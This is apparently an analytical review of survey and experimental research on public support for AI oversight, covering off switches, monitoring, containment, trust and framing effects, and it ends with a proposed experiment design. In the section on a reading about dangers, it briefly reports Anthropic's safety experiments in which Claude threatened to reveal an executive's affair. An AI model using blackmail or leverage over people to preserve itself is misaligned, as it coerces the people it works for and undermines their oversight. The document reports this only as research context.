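Polls differ on whether young people are more or less worried about AI than older people. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters aged 18 to 34 were the least worried group. 74% of them wanted the off switch, compared with 86% of all voters, and 50% preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% overall. The margin of error for an age group this size is probably between 7 and 9 points, so young voters' support for required review could be well above or below half. AP-NORC instead found more concern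 among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. Annenberg's summer survey also found no sign that young people want less regulation, since 74% of people aged 18 to 29 said the government had done too little, compared with 70% of those 65 and over.

Differences in questions and samples may explain some of this disagreement. Annenberg recruits its panel by random selection, whereas the institute's respondents volunteered for online panels. Young volunteers may like technology more than other people their age. Some may also answer carelessly, which would pull a figure as high as 86% towards the middle, although the institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks. The age gap in the institute's survey therefore needs confirmation before anyone concludes that support for oversight will fade as younger voters replace older ones.

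### An experiment in seven countries

Most of these polls are American and ask people to judge one feature of oversight at a time. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested three features together with a conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of proposals with randomly varied features and asks which they prefer. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in seven countries compared proposed rules for AI that varied in purpose (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), author (government authorities or technology firms) and level (national or international).

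For example, a respondent might compare national rules written by technology firms to encourage innovation with international rules written by governments to protect people. Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being chosen. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

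| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Technology firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 | −1.6 | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |

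The purpose of the proposed rules affected support about four times as much as who wrote them or whether they were national or international. Respondents chose national, government-written rules to promote innovation about 43.7% of the time. Changing the purpose to safety added 12.5 percentage points, and making the rules international added another 2.9. International, government-written safety rules were therefore the most popular combination, at about 59%. The least popular, national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, had a predicted share of about 41%.

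The preference for safety was strong in Britain, Germany and the United States, but in India and China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Large majorities in American polls therefore cannot represent world opinion, and they may not represent the views of influential people either. Across the seven countries, the safety effect was 8.5 points smaller among respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among those with none of these.

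The 12.5-point effect understates how often respondents chose safety over innovation when the two were paired. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice and the whole effect came from the other 57%. Dividing 12.5 by 0.57 gives a gap of about 22 points, which means respondents chose safety over innovation by roughly 61% to 39%. The same calculation gives about 65% for safety in the United States, fairly close to the 69% who preferred a focus on safety review in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where respondents could also say they were not sure.

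The two studies' results differ much more on who should write the rules. In the institute's survey, government-led standards beat company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In the experiment, by the same calculation, Americans preferred government-written rules by only about 52.5% to 47.5%. The institute's wording probably raised support for government-led standards, because it told respondents that the risks could affect the public and national security, and that companies would judge their own compliance under the company-led approach. Respondents in the experiment saw only a short label and had two other features to consider. Americans seem to care more about protection from harm than about who provides it, at least until they are told that companies would be checking themselves.

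The experiment also showed that people making a forced choice tend to favor the first option. Respondents picked the first proposal 55.8% of the time, whatever it contained. Its 11.6-point lead over the second was almost as large as the effect of purpose. Random assignment kept this tendency from distorting the experiment's averages, but it can distort a poll that always lists options in the same order. In the AI Policy Institute's published questions, the option with lighter oversight comes first in all five forced choices about federal oversight. If respondents saw that order, the tendency would have reduced measured support for oversight.

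The near-zero effect of international rules in the United States may hide a partisan split. Fox News (2026) found in May that about six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act independently.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, "safety" was a purpose rather than a specific measure, so the results don't show whether people who chose it wanted an off switch. They might have wanted safer working conditions, limits on police surveillance or a ban on autonomous weapons.

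### Support for each measure

Off switches have the clearest support. Besides the 86%, participants in Engagious (2026), a test of messages about AI, backed a "kill switch" for companies to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. But the 86% endorsed a goal, and they could still disagree about how it should work in practice, including who should control the switch. People may also want the government to have a power without expecting it to use it well. In another survey, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, majorities in every age group doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI.

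The polling on monitoring covers testing before release, but pollsters do not appear to have asked about watching a system after release. Between 59% and 71% of voters supported the various forms of pre-release testing in the support-or-oppose questions. The closest questions to post-release monitoring concern what happens after someone notices a problem. Engagious found support for making AI companies report incidents, and 69% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents supported legal protection for employees who report risks. Support for testing may not extend to continuous monitoring, because watching an AI assistant at work could involve recording what its users type.

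There appears to be no published poll on containment. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 70% supported compulsory cybersecurity for advanced AI, but the stated aim was to keep foreign governments out rather than to contain a model. The 78% who chose safeguards over no regulation endorsed preventing AI from "evading human control", but the same option also included stopping people from using AI to make bioweapons, so the result doesn't show how many people supported each goal. In the Quinnipiac survey, 52% of adults worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Containment mainly addresses the less common worry, so pollsters would need to ask about it separately before anyone could claim that the public supports it as strongly as an off switch.

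## Do people who trust AI want less oversight?

People who trust AI, or the companies that make it, are less supportive of slowing or banning its development. These links are moderate and may not extend to monitoring or off switches, which the most detailed study did not ask about. The evidence comes from survey correlations, so it cannot show whether increasing people's trust would change their views.

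Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from mid-2023. They measured trust in AI by averaging respondents' trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. They then compared this average with support for slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation, and with support for banning sentient AI, smarter-than-human AI and the data centres that could train it.

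The researchers used regression to estimate how support for slowing AI differed between people who had different levels of trust but were alike in other measured respects. Support was 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower for each additional SD of trust in AI, and 0.27 SD lower for each additional SD of trust in AI companies. It was 0.23 SD higher for each additional SD of trust in government.

Support for slowing AI was measured on a seven-point scale and had a standard deviation (SD) of 1.56 points. A one-SD difference in trust in AI, about 1.6 points, went with a difference of 0.37 SD in support, or about 0.6 points. So even a large difference in trust went with a fairly small difference in support.

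Most people who trusted AI a little more than average probably still leaned towards slowing it. Average support for slowing AI was 4.8, where 4 is neutral, and its simple correlation with trust in AI was −0.46. Based on these figures, expected support would fall to neutral at a trust rating of about 5.7 out of 7, compared with the average rating of 3.9.

The study provides less evidence about oversight measures. A person who enjoys using a chatbot might oppose a ban on better ones but have no objection to an off switch. Someone might even trust AI because they assume it has one. The score for trust in companies has a similar problem because one of its three questions asked whether the creators of an AI could "control all current and future versions" of it. People who said yes trusted companies partly because they thought companies were in control.

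### How much of the link is perceived risk?

Respondents also rated how strongly they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. When Bullock and colleagues added these answers to the regression, the links between trust and support became much weaker. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations (SDs), associated with a one-SD increase in each attitude.

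| Attitude | Slowing AI, before adding risk | Slowing AI, after adding risk | Bans, before adding risk | Bans, after adding risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

Perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI much better than any kind of trust did. Trust in companies was no longer clearly linked to support for bans, since the estimate of +0.05 is small enough to be due to chance.

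About half of the link between trust in AI and support for slowing it overlaps with perceived risk. Two explanations fit the regression equally well. Trusting AI may make it seem less dangerous, so that people see less need to slow it. The whole 0.37 would then be an effect of trust, with about half of it coming through lower perceived risk. Alternatively, people may decide that AI is dangerous for other reasons, such as a news story about an accident, and then both distrust it and want to slow it. In that case, at most 0.18 is an effect of trust.

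The questions also overlap. Someone who agrees that robots "may be harmful to me personally" has almost said that they do not trust robots, so it is hard to hold one answer constant while the other changes. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, may distort the results for bans too, because every question about risk and bans asked for agreement with a statement worded in the same direction. This would make fear of AI and support for bans look more closely related than they are. It would also hide some of the negative link between trust in AI and support for bans, because the trust questions asked for agreement too.

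### Why trust in government is a special case

Trust in government appears to increase support for slowing AI, but only in a comparison between people who trust AI and its makers equally. The simple correlation was −0.05, which is close to zero. It differs from the regression result because people who trusted government also tended to trust companies (a correlation of 0.50) and AI (0.39), and both of those kinds of trust went with less support. Adding up the direct and indirect links gives:

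*0.23 + (0.50 × −0.27) + (0.39 × −0.37) ≈ −0.05*

The positive and negative links almost cancel out, so a pollster who knew only that an American trusted the government could have inferred very little about whether that person wanted to slow AI.

The government score also measured more than trust. Only one of its three questions was about trust in governments, and the average answer was 3.1 out of 7. The other two were about whether governments had the power to regulate AI, and averaged about 4.8. A person can think the government is able to regulate AI and still doubt that it will do so honestly.

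Bullock and colleagues repeated the analysis with the trust question alone. The link with support for slowing AI fell from +0.23 to +0.09, or about 0.14 points on the seven-point scale, and the simple correlation was negative, at −0.28. Much of the apparent effect of trust in government therefore seems to come from the belief that regulation can work, which is plausible because people have little reason to support a rule that nobody can enforce.

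The Pew Research Center (2025) found that in 19 countries, people more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it effectively. The gap in Greece was 35 percentage points. Some people may be excited because they expect good regulation, while others may be optimistic about both technology and government. In either case, when a poll shows high trust in regulators, many of the respondents may not be very worried about AI.

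Confidence in regulators can also depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026, Democrats doubted the US government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans did. The Trump administration's record on AI is a likely reason. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's survey four months later, Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to want a guaranteed off switch, so their doubts about the government do not seem to have turned them against oversight.

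### How distrust can create demand for regulation

People can want rules from a government they distrust. *Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 paper by the economists Aghion, Algan and colleagues, suggests this is because people who distrust business may prefer even a corrupt regulator to none.

In one model, some people are considerate and others would harm everyone else if they ran a business, for example by polluting. Voters decide whether people need a permit from an official to open a business. Honest officials refuse permits because they fear the harm. Dishonest officials sell permits for bribes, which only inconsiderate owners will pay.

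Suppose half the population is dishonest, profits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each dishonest owner causes 1.5 units of harm. If anyone can open a business, the average profit is 0.5 and the average harm is 0.75, so society loses 0.25 units per person.

Under the permit system, half the officials are dishonest, and the bribe that earns them the most is 0.5. Only dishonest owners who expect a profit above 0.5 will pay it. That leaves one eighth of the population (½ × ½ × ½) running businesses, with an average profit of 0.75. Since each of them causes 1.5 units of harm, society loses about 0.09 units per person. Voters are still better off with this corrupt system than with unrestricted business. If only a fifth of the population were dishonest, unrestricted business would produce a gain of 0.2 units per person, and voters would not want permits.

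Applied to AI, the model implies that people who expect developers to cut corners could sensibly want a regulator even if they expect it to be weak or biased. A British poll fits this prediction. According to the news site TechRound, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found that 89% of respondents supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. If everyone answered both questions, at least 73% held both views. However, the word "independent" may have affected the answers, since people who distrust ministers may have more faith in a regulator that ministers do not control.

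Aghion and colleagues tested their theory on economic regulation, using surveys from up to 57 countries. Entrepreneurs had to complete more steps to open a business in countries where more people said that "you need to be very careful" in dealing with others. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. The pattern did not hold when the comparison included only poor countries.

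Surveys of individuals gave similar but weaker results. People with no confidence in major companies scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for government responsibility. The most relevant evidence comes from former communist countries, where people who distrusted the government were 3.2 percentage points *more* likely to say that a planned economy might be preferable to a market economy, and people who distrusted foreign companies were 7.8 points more likely. These differences are small, but the first is the opposite of what common sense would predict.

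In both this theory and the AI survey, people who trust business less want more regulation. But Bullock and colleagues expected trust in the regulator to increase support for rules, whereas Aghion and colleagues showed why people might want rules even when they don't trust the regulator. Both could be right if distrust of companies makes people want regulation, but doubts about whether the government can enforce it make some of them less supportive. The economists' evidence is mostly about prices, wages and permits, so it supports the general idea better than any specific prediction about AI.

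### Trust and the choice of overseer

Newer surveys suggest that trust may affect whom people want in charge of AI more than whether they want any oversight. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 how important it was that the most capable AI systems be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 48% gave the highest rating and 78% gave 6 or more. However, the question combined monitoring with oversight, and few people would object to a "responsible" entity.

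The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an overseer, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as no opinion, but some of these respondents may have distrusted every option. If so, demand for oversight would be strong among people who trusted nobody on the list to run AI.

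People who considered monitoring more important were less inclined to trust companies. Each extra point on the ten-point scale was associated with 9% lower odds of choosing private firms rather than "none of the above", 12% higher odds of choosing the US government, and 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Someone who rated monitoring at 10 would have about 38% lower odds of choosing private firms than someone who rated it at 5.

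This evidence bears more directly on oversight than the results on bans do, and it suggests the same conclusion. But operating an AI system is different from checking it. Someone might trust a company to run a model because they expect the government to inspect it, just as passengers trust airlines to fly planes without wanting them to certify their own safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link for trust in companies when they asked a more general question, how far respondents in their seven-country survey agreed that "AI requires regulation". People with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale than those with low trust, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second analysis, which counted only whether people agreed, the high-trust group had about 30% higher odds of agreeing. Trust in government made no clear difference. People who saw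 AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis held perceived risk constant, and when Bullock and colleagues did the same, trust in companies was only weakly linked to support for slowing AI and not linked to support for bans. The questions also differed. "Requires regulation" could mean a rule about labelling AI images, which people who trust Google or OpenAI have little reason to oppose. General confidence in technology companies is different from believing that AI developers put safety before profits. Finally, some respondents may give high ratings to everything, which would create a positive link between trust and support for regulation.

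Trust did matter when Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between proposals. Respondents who trusted their government had a stronger preference for rules written by government authorities. Those who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government rules, but still slightly preferred them to company rules. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the findings need to be replicated.

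### What causes the correlation?

Trust might directly reduce support for oversight. A person who thinks developers are careful may see an inspection as a waste of money. If this is the main cause, rhetoric that makes people more trusting would also weaken support for oversight.

Its effect could still be small. Suppose a campaign raised trust in AI by 0.2 SD, which would be a reasonable success. If the whole 0.37 is an effect of trust, support for slowing AI would fall by 0.2 × 0.37, or about 0.07 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, support would drop from 86% to about 84%, or from 50% to 47%. If only the 0.18 is an effect of trust, the fall would be about half that. These estimates assume that support for oversight measures would change as much as support for slowdowns, which nobody has established.

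Perceived risk could instead explain both answers. Someone who reads that an AI agent hacked into another company's computers might trust AI less and want more control over it, without one reaction causing the other. Telling that person to trust AI would do little to change their support for oversight unless it also changed how dangerous they think AI is. The survey results are compatible with this explanation, and perceived risk predicted support for oversight in both the American and the seven-country data. However, trust may also affect how people judge risk.

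People's views on regulation may shape what they say about trust in AI. A person who opposes most government intervention may say that AI companies are trustworthy because this makes the case against regulation easier to defend. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political preference and on whether people thought the EU's planned AI rules were adequate. However, the analysis did not include trust in AI or its makers. It also assumed that any influence ran from politics to views on regulation, so it could not have detected influence in the other direction.

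Regulation could also increase trust, as the European Union hopes it will. Patients who know that a regulator has tested a medical AI system may trust it for that reason, and they would probably want to keep the tests. Trust and support for oversight would then rise together, which could partly hide a negative effect of trust on that support in surveys taken at a single time. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, regulation instead reduces trust, because considerate people refuse to pay bribes and so gain nothing from a business, which gives families less reason to raise considerate children.

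Surveys that follow the same people over time could help separate these accounts by showing whether trust changes before or after support for oversight does. But something else could change both, so experiments that vary how a text describes AI are a more direct test. Researchers would need to measure perceived risk as well as trust, because a text that makes AI sound trustworthy will probably also make it sound less dangerous.

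## Does describing AI as trustworthy or humanlike change opinion?

People's opinions of AI change little when a writer swaps a few words in a description of it. Researchers have tested calling AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable", and using anthropomorphic language instead of plain technical language. These are the closest wording experiments to trust-versus-control rhetoric. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which some people read about trusting AI and others read about controlling it before answering questions on oversight.

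*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) comes close to testing trust-versus-control rhetoric. The researchers wrote texts about using AI for tax, welfare and bail decisions, some of which warned that people might be unable to assess or contest the AI's decisions. They planned to measure how the texts affected readers' trust in government and sense of control, but none of the texts argued for trust over control or control over trust.

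Some research suggests that wording could affect opinion about AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, cites research in which calling crime a "virus" instead of a "beast" made people favour rehabilitation over punishment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans, though those messages changed the argument as well as the words.

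### "Trustworthy" or "reliable"

The European Union promotes "trustworthy AI", while some philosophers say that a machine can be reliable but not trustworthy. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, tested whether the choice of word affects the public. They randomly assigned each of 478 people one of two definitions. Both included the requirement that AI should obey the law. The "trustworthy" definition added that AI should do the right thing for ethical reasons and "care about ethical norms". The "reliable" definition added that AI should consistently produce the expected results.

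Participants then imagined driving a car whose AI chose a route, parked in a tight space or steered around an obstacle. Both groups read the same stories, except that one group "trusted" a "trustworthy" AI and the other "relied on" a "reliable" one. They gave these average ratings on a five-point scale:

| Question | "Trustworthy" AI | "Reliable" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the AI accountable? | 3.47 | 3.53 |
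| Does the AI deserve blame? | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Would you feel confident driving with it? | 3.42 | 3.50 |
| Would you feel confident learning to drive with it? | 3.52 | 3.59 |

Chance could easily explain all four differences. Dorsch and Deroy had expected people to blame a "trustworthy" AI less, but they did not.

The participants also answered eight general questions about accepting AI in cars, and the label affected their answers to two. People who read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to think it would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048) and that it cares about people's well-being (p = 0.003). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect. With a 5% threshold, eight independent questions have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the result for ease of use is weak.

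The result for well-being is firmer. The researchers estimate from their statistical model that about 36% of the "trustworthy" group agreed that AI in cars cares about people's well-being, compared with 26% of the "reliable" group. But the "trustworthy" group had just read that such AI should "care" about ethics, and some may simply have repeated the idea, a problem Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge.

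If the effect is real, it resembles the mistake Schneier warns about, in which people think of a commercial service as a friend. But the two groups were about equally willing to use AI in cars and felt equally positive about it. European lawmakers may therefore lose little by replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable".

We learn less about oversight from the experiment because participants judged whether the AI was to blame, not whether its manufacturer should face inspections. Two people who blame a parking system equally could still disagree about who should test it.

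### Humanlike descriptions of products

Journalists and companies often write that an AI system "knows", "decides" or "tells" people something. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether this language makes people trust a product more. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two self-driving vehicles, and wrote a humanlike and a plain description of each. Most of the 954 participants lived in South Africa or the United Kingdom.

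Each participant saw all eight pairs. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had a humanlike description and the other had a plain one. Some participants chose the product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, some chose the one they thought would give its users better results, and others made both choices.

Humanlike language did not clearly increase trust. When thinking about their own use, people chose the product with the humanlike description 2,544 times and the one with the plain description 2,441 times (51% to 49%), a gap small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.14). The result for users in general was almost identical.

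The kind of product mattered more. People chose the humanlike description of personal assistants about 56% of the time in both rounds of the study. They also preferred humanlike descriptions of recommendation systems, which suggest things such as hobbies or investments. For drones, they preferred plain descriptions in one round but not in the next. The study included many such comparisons, so some of the differences are probably due to chance, but the result for assistants is less likely to be because it appeared twice.

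Participants' comments help to explain why the language mattered so little. Many distrusted both products and picked the one that would do less damage if it failed, and the wording did not change that risk. One said they would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people.

The plain descriptions, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with phrases such as "automatic pattern matching", also caused some confusion. One participant who chose a plainly described personal assistant wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Removing humanlike language had hidden the fact that the product was AI. A campaigner who did the same could leave readers unsure whether a proposed law on AI covered the product.

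Because participants had to choose one product from each pair, the study shows which they trusted more but not how much they trusted either. It did not measure support for regulating the products.

### Humanlike language in longer articles

A product description of fewer than 80 words may be too short to change anyone's view of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people read seven or eight pages from three published articles. The articles covered either large language models, which power chatbots, or recommendation systems. The researchers edited each article into a humanlike version and a plain version with the same content. One humanlike version states that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version has "the mechanisms behind them".

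The experiment included 815 Americans without a background in computer science: 718 read one of the four sets of edited articles, and the other 97 read a separate text about the dangers of AI. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

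Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors because a non-significant result on an ordinary test is not necessarily evidence of no effect. A Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made a difference of the size the researchers considered plausible. They treat factors below 3 as inconclusive.

When they combined the two technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect, and the other was inconclusive. The results for fear of losing control were less uniform:

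| Subject of the articles | Extra agreement after humanlike wording, on a five-point scale | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models | +0.12 | 1.94 (inconclusive) |
| Recommendation systems | −0.06 | 4.88 |
| Both combined | +0.03 | 7.14 |

The combined result is the average of a small rise and a smaller fall. It is fairly good evidence that humanlike wording has no general effect on fear of losing control. But arguments about off switches mostly concern systems built on language models, and for those the experiment is inconclusive, because the 0.12 rise in worry could be a small real effect or chance.

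The Bayes factors also depend on the researchers' assumption that a real effect would typically be about half a point on the five-point scale. If they had expected a quarter of a point, the factor would have been 1.09 for language models, which is no evidence either way, and an inconclusive 2.58 for recommendation systems. The experiment is therefore better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

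The subject of the articles made a much larger difference than the wording. The later questions about control were more extreme than the earlier ones, such as whether people might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but only by about 0.35 points among people who had read about language models, compared with 0.72 among those who had read about recommendation systems. This gap of 0.37 is about 12 times the combined effect of wording and much too large to be due to chance. People seem to have worried more about control when they had a more capable technology in mind.

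Reading articles that described language models in humanlike terms did not make participants' own language more humanlike either. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and there was strong evidence (a Bayes factor of about 18) that the articles' wording made no difference.

### A warning can weaken faith in testing

The text about dangers tested whether one reading session could change opinions at all. It included excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of experiments in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

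This text did change opinions. On a five-point scale where higher numbers are more favourable, ratings of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively.

Both figures compare the same people before and after reading. The question about society stayed the same, but the questions about testing changed. Before reading, people judged whether testing could eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and protect people from harm. Afterwards, they judged whether it could prevent harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Changing the questions could by itself change the answers.

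The other groups answered the same two sets of questions, and their confidence in testing rose by between 0.13 and 0.27 points. The change of questions therefore cannot easily explain why confidence fell among people who read about dangers. Compared with the average for the other groups, confidence among these people fell by about half a point, more than their own before-and-after figures show.

A frightening story about AI could be a problem for people who campaign for oversight, because it may convince readers both that something must be done and that tests will not help. Bullock and colleagues found more support for slowing AI among people who thought governments could regulate it, so people who lose faith in a remedy might be less willing to back it. But the effect could also go the other way, since someone who doubts that tests can predict what a system will do has a good reason to want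 an off switch. Hou and colleagues did not ask about either policy.

The readers' doubts may also have been reasonable. Anthropic discovered the blackmail by testing its model, so tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but the questions were about whether testing can *prevent* harm. It can do that only if someone acts on the results. A warning that also explained what happened after a failed test might reduce people's confidence less.

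### Does calling AI autonomous increase support for bans?

None of these wording experiments measured support for a policy. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) measured it in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In one version, Corion was autonomous, so it could turn itself on at any time and change its own goals. In another, it stayed off until someone turned it on. The researchers also varied whether Corion was sentient, or able to sense and feel.

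This changes the facts about Corion as well as the words, so it should have a stronger effect than a change of label. An assistant that turns itself on also resembles what people fear when they talk about losing control. Participants then rated three statements in favour of banning advanced forms of AI.

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on support for bans | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
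|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | No clear change | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Higher |
| 3 | 741 | No clear change | Lower |
| 4 | 1,451 | No clear change | No clear change |

Describing AI as sentient raised support by 0.30 SD in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and had no visible effect in the largest. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's arrival or a change in how they presented the two qualities might explain the reversal. A simpler explanation is that the description has little consistent effect and at least one of the smaller experiments was misleading.

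Describing AI as autonomous made people see it as more harmful in every experiment, but never clearly changed their support for bans. This is compatible with the strong link between perceived risk and support for bans in Bullock and colleagues' survey, because the expected effect on support is small. In the first experiment, the description raised perceived harm by 0.28 SD, and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.51. If the correlation arose entirely because perceived harm increases support, support would rise by 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14 SD. The estimated rise was 0.12 SD, which is too small for an experiment with 254 people to distinguish from zero.

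In the largest experiment, describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived harm by about 0.11 SD. The same calculation, with that experiment's correlation of 0.58, predicts a rise in support of about 0.06 SD. A sample of 1,451 people is too small to detect that rise reliably, but large enough to make an effect much above 0.1 SD unlikely. Reading about one AI that acts on its own seems to make people slightly more afraid of AI in general, and any effect on their support for policy is even smaller.

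The policy questions are only loosely related to oversight. One was about a proposed global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which someone could reject while still wanting every AI system to have an off switch.

### What a single reading cannot show

All these participants read something once and answered questions soon afterwards. Hou and colleagues point out that an effect too small to detect after one article might grow with repetition. It might also fade when people hear the other side.

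None of the experiments tested whether the speaker matters. People might find talk of "trust" reassuring from a doctor but self-serving from the head of an AI company, and those who distrust the speaker might even shift toward the opposite view. The text about dangers included Hinton's warnings, but no group read the same warnings from an unknown author, so the experiment cannot show whether his name made them more convincing.

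The phrase "trustworthy AI" also differs from trust-versus-control rhetoric because it describes a quality that a system has or should have, and readers can still want any amount of supervision. "Build trust with AI instead of trying to control it" is policy advice. A listener can infer that the speaker opposes controls, and anyone who respects the speaker has a reason to oppose them too. Such rhetoric could therefore affect opinion more than a label does, and the results for labels cannot rule that out.

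Reading about a humanlike AI is also different from talking to one and then deciding whether to switch it off.

### How to run the missing experiment

A direct test needs four groups. Three would read the same short, neutral paragraph about AI, with a different final sentence for each group, and the fourth would read nothing.

| Group | Final sentence |
|---|---|
| Trust | "People should build trust with AI instead of trying to control it." |
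| Control | "People should keep AI under control instead of trusting it." |
| Both | "People should keep AI under control so that they can trust it." |
| No text | (None) |

The sentences don't report accidents or make claims about what AI can do, so a difference between the groups would come from the framing. The "both" sentence is needed because the word "trust" may not lower support for oversight by itself. If the trust sentence lowered support and the "both" sentence did not, the likely cause would be the claim that people must choose between trust and control.

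Everyone would then say how strongly they support or oppose three rules. One would require companies to monitor advanced AI while people are using it, even if this means recording some of what users type. Another would require a tested way to shut a system down, even if that interrupts services people rely on. The third would limit which networks, accounts and equipment a system can reach, even if this makes it less useful. Each rule includes a drawback because otherwise nearly everyone might support it, leaving little room for a message to raise support. Questions about trust and perceived risk would come afterwards so they could not influence the answers about policy.

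FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) offers a partial model for studying this question. The institute tested messages about bias, responsibility and rights on 7,867 American adults. It kept each message on screen for at least 30 seconds, randomized the order of questions about policy support, and included a group that read no message. But one round divided 2,931 people among 12 messages and a no-message group, or about 225 people each if the groups were equal. If 86% of people supported a policy without a message, groups of that size could reliably detect a drop only if support fell to about 76% or lower.

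The number of people needed in each group depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

*p₁* and *p₂* are the shares in support in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The AI Policy Institute's figure for support for an off switch is 86%. Detecting a fall from 86% to 81% would require 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1539) ÷ 0.0025, or about 860 people.

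| Change in support | People per group | People in all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 86% to 81% | About 860 | About 3,440 |
| 86% to 84% | About 5,000 | About 20,000 |
| 65% to 57% | About 580 | About 2,320 |

A modest trust campaign might lower support from 86% to 84% if the whole correlation between trusting AI and opposing slowdowns were causal. Detecting that fall would take almost six times as many people as detecting a fall to 81%. The last row represents the same shift in underlying attitudes as the first, about 0.2 SD, but the shift is easier to detect because the policy starts with less support. Mentioning the cost of each rule would probably also make shifts easier to detect, by lowering initial support.

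The researchers could save money by comparing average ratings on a seven-point scale, which would need only about 390 people per group to detect a shift of 0.2 SD. Testing three rules makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction for this raises the number of people needed from 860 to about 1,150. The main comparison should be between the trust and control groups, and the researchers should publish that choice before collecting answers.

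They would also need to recruit extra people. Dorsch and Deroy excluded 139 of their 617 recruits, mostly for failing language or attention checks. At a similar rate, they would need to recruit about 4,400 people to end up with 3,440. Attention checks should come before the message so that a dull or confusing text cannot cause more people to fail them in one group than another.

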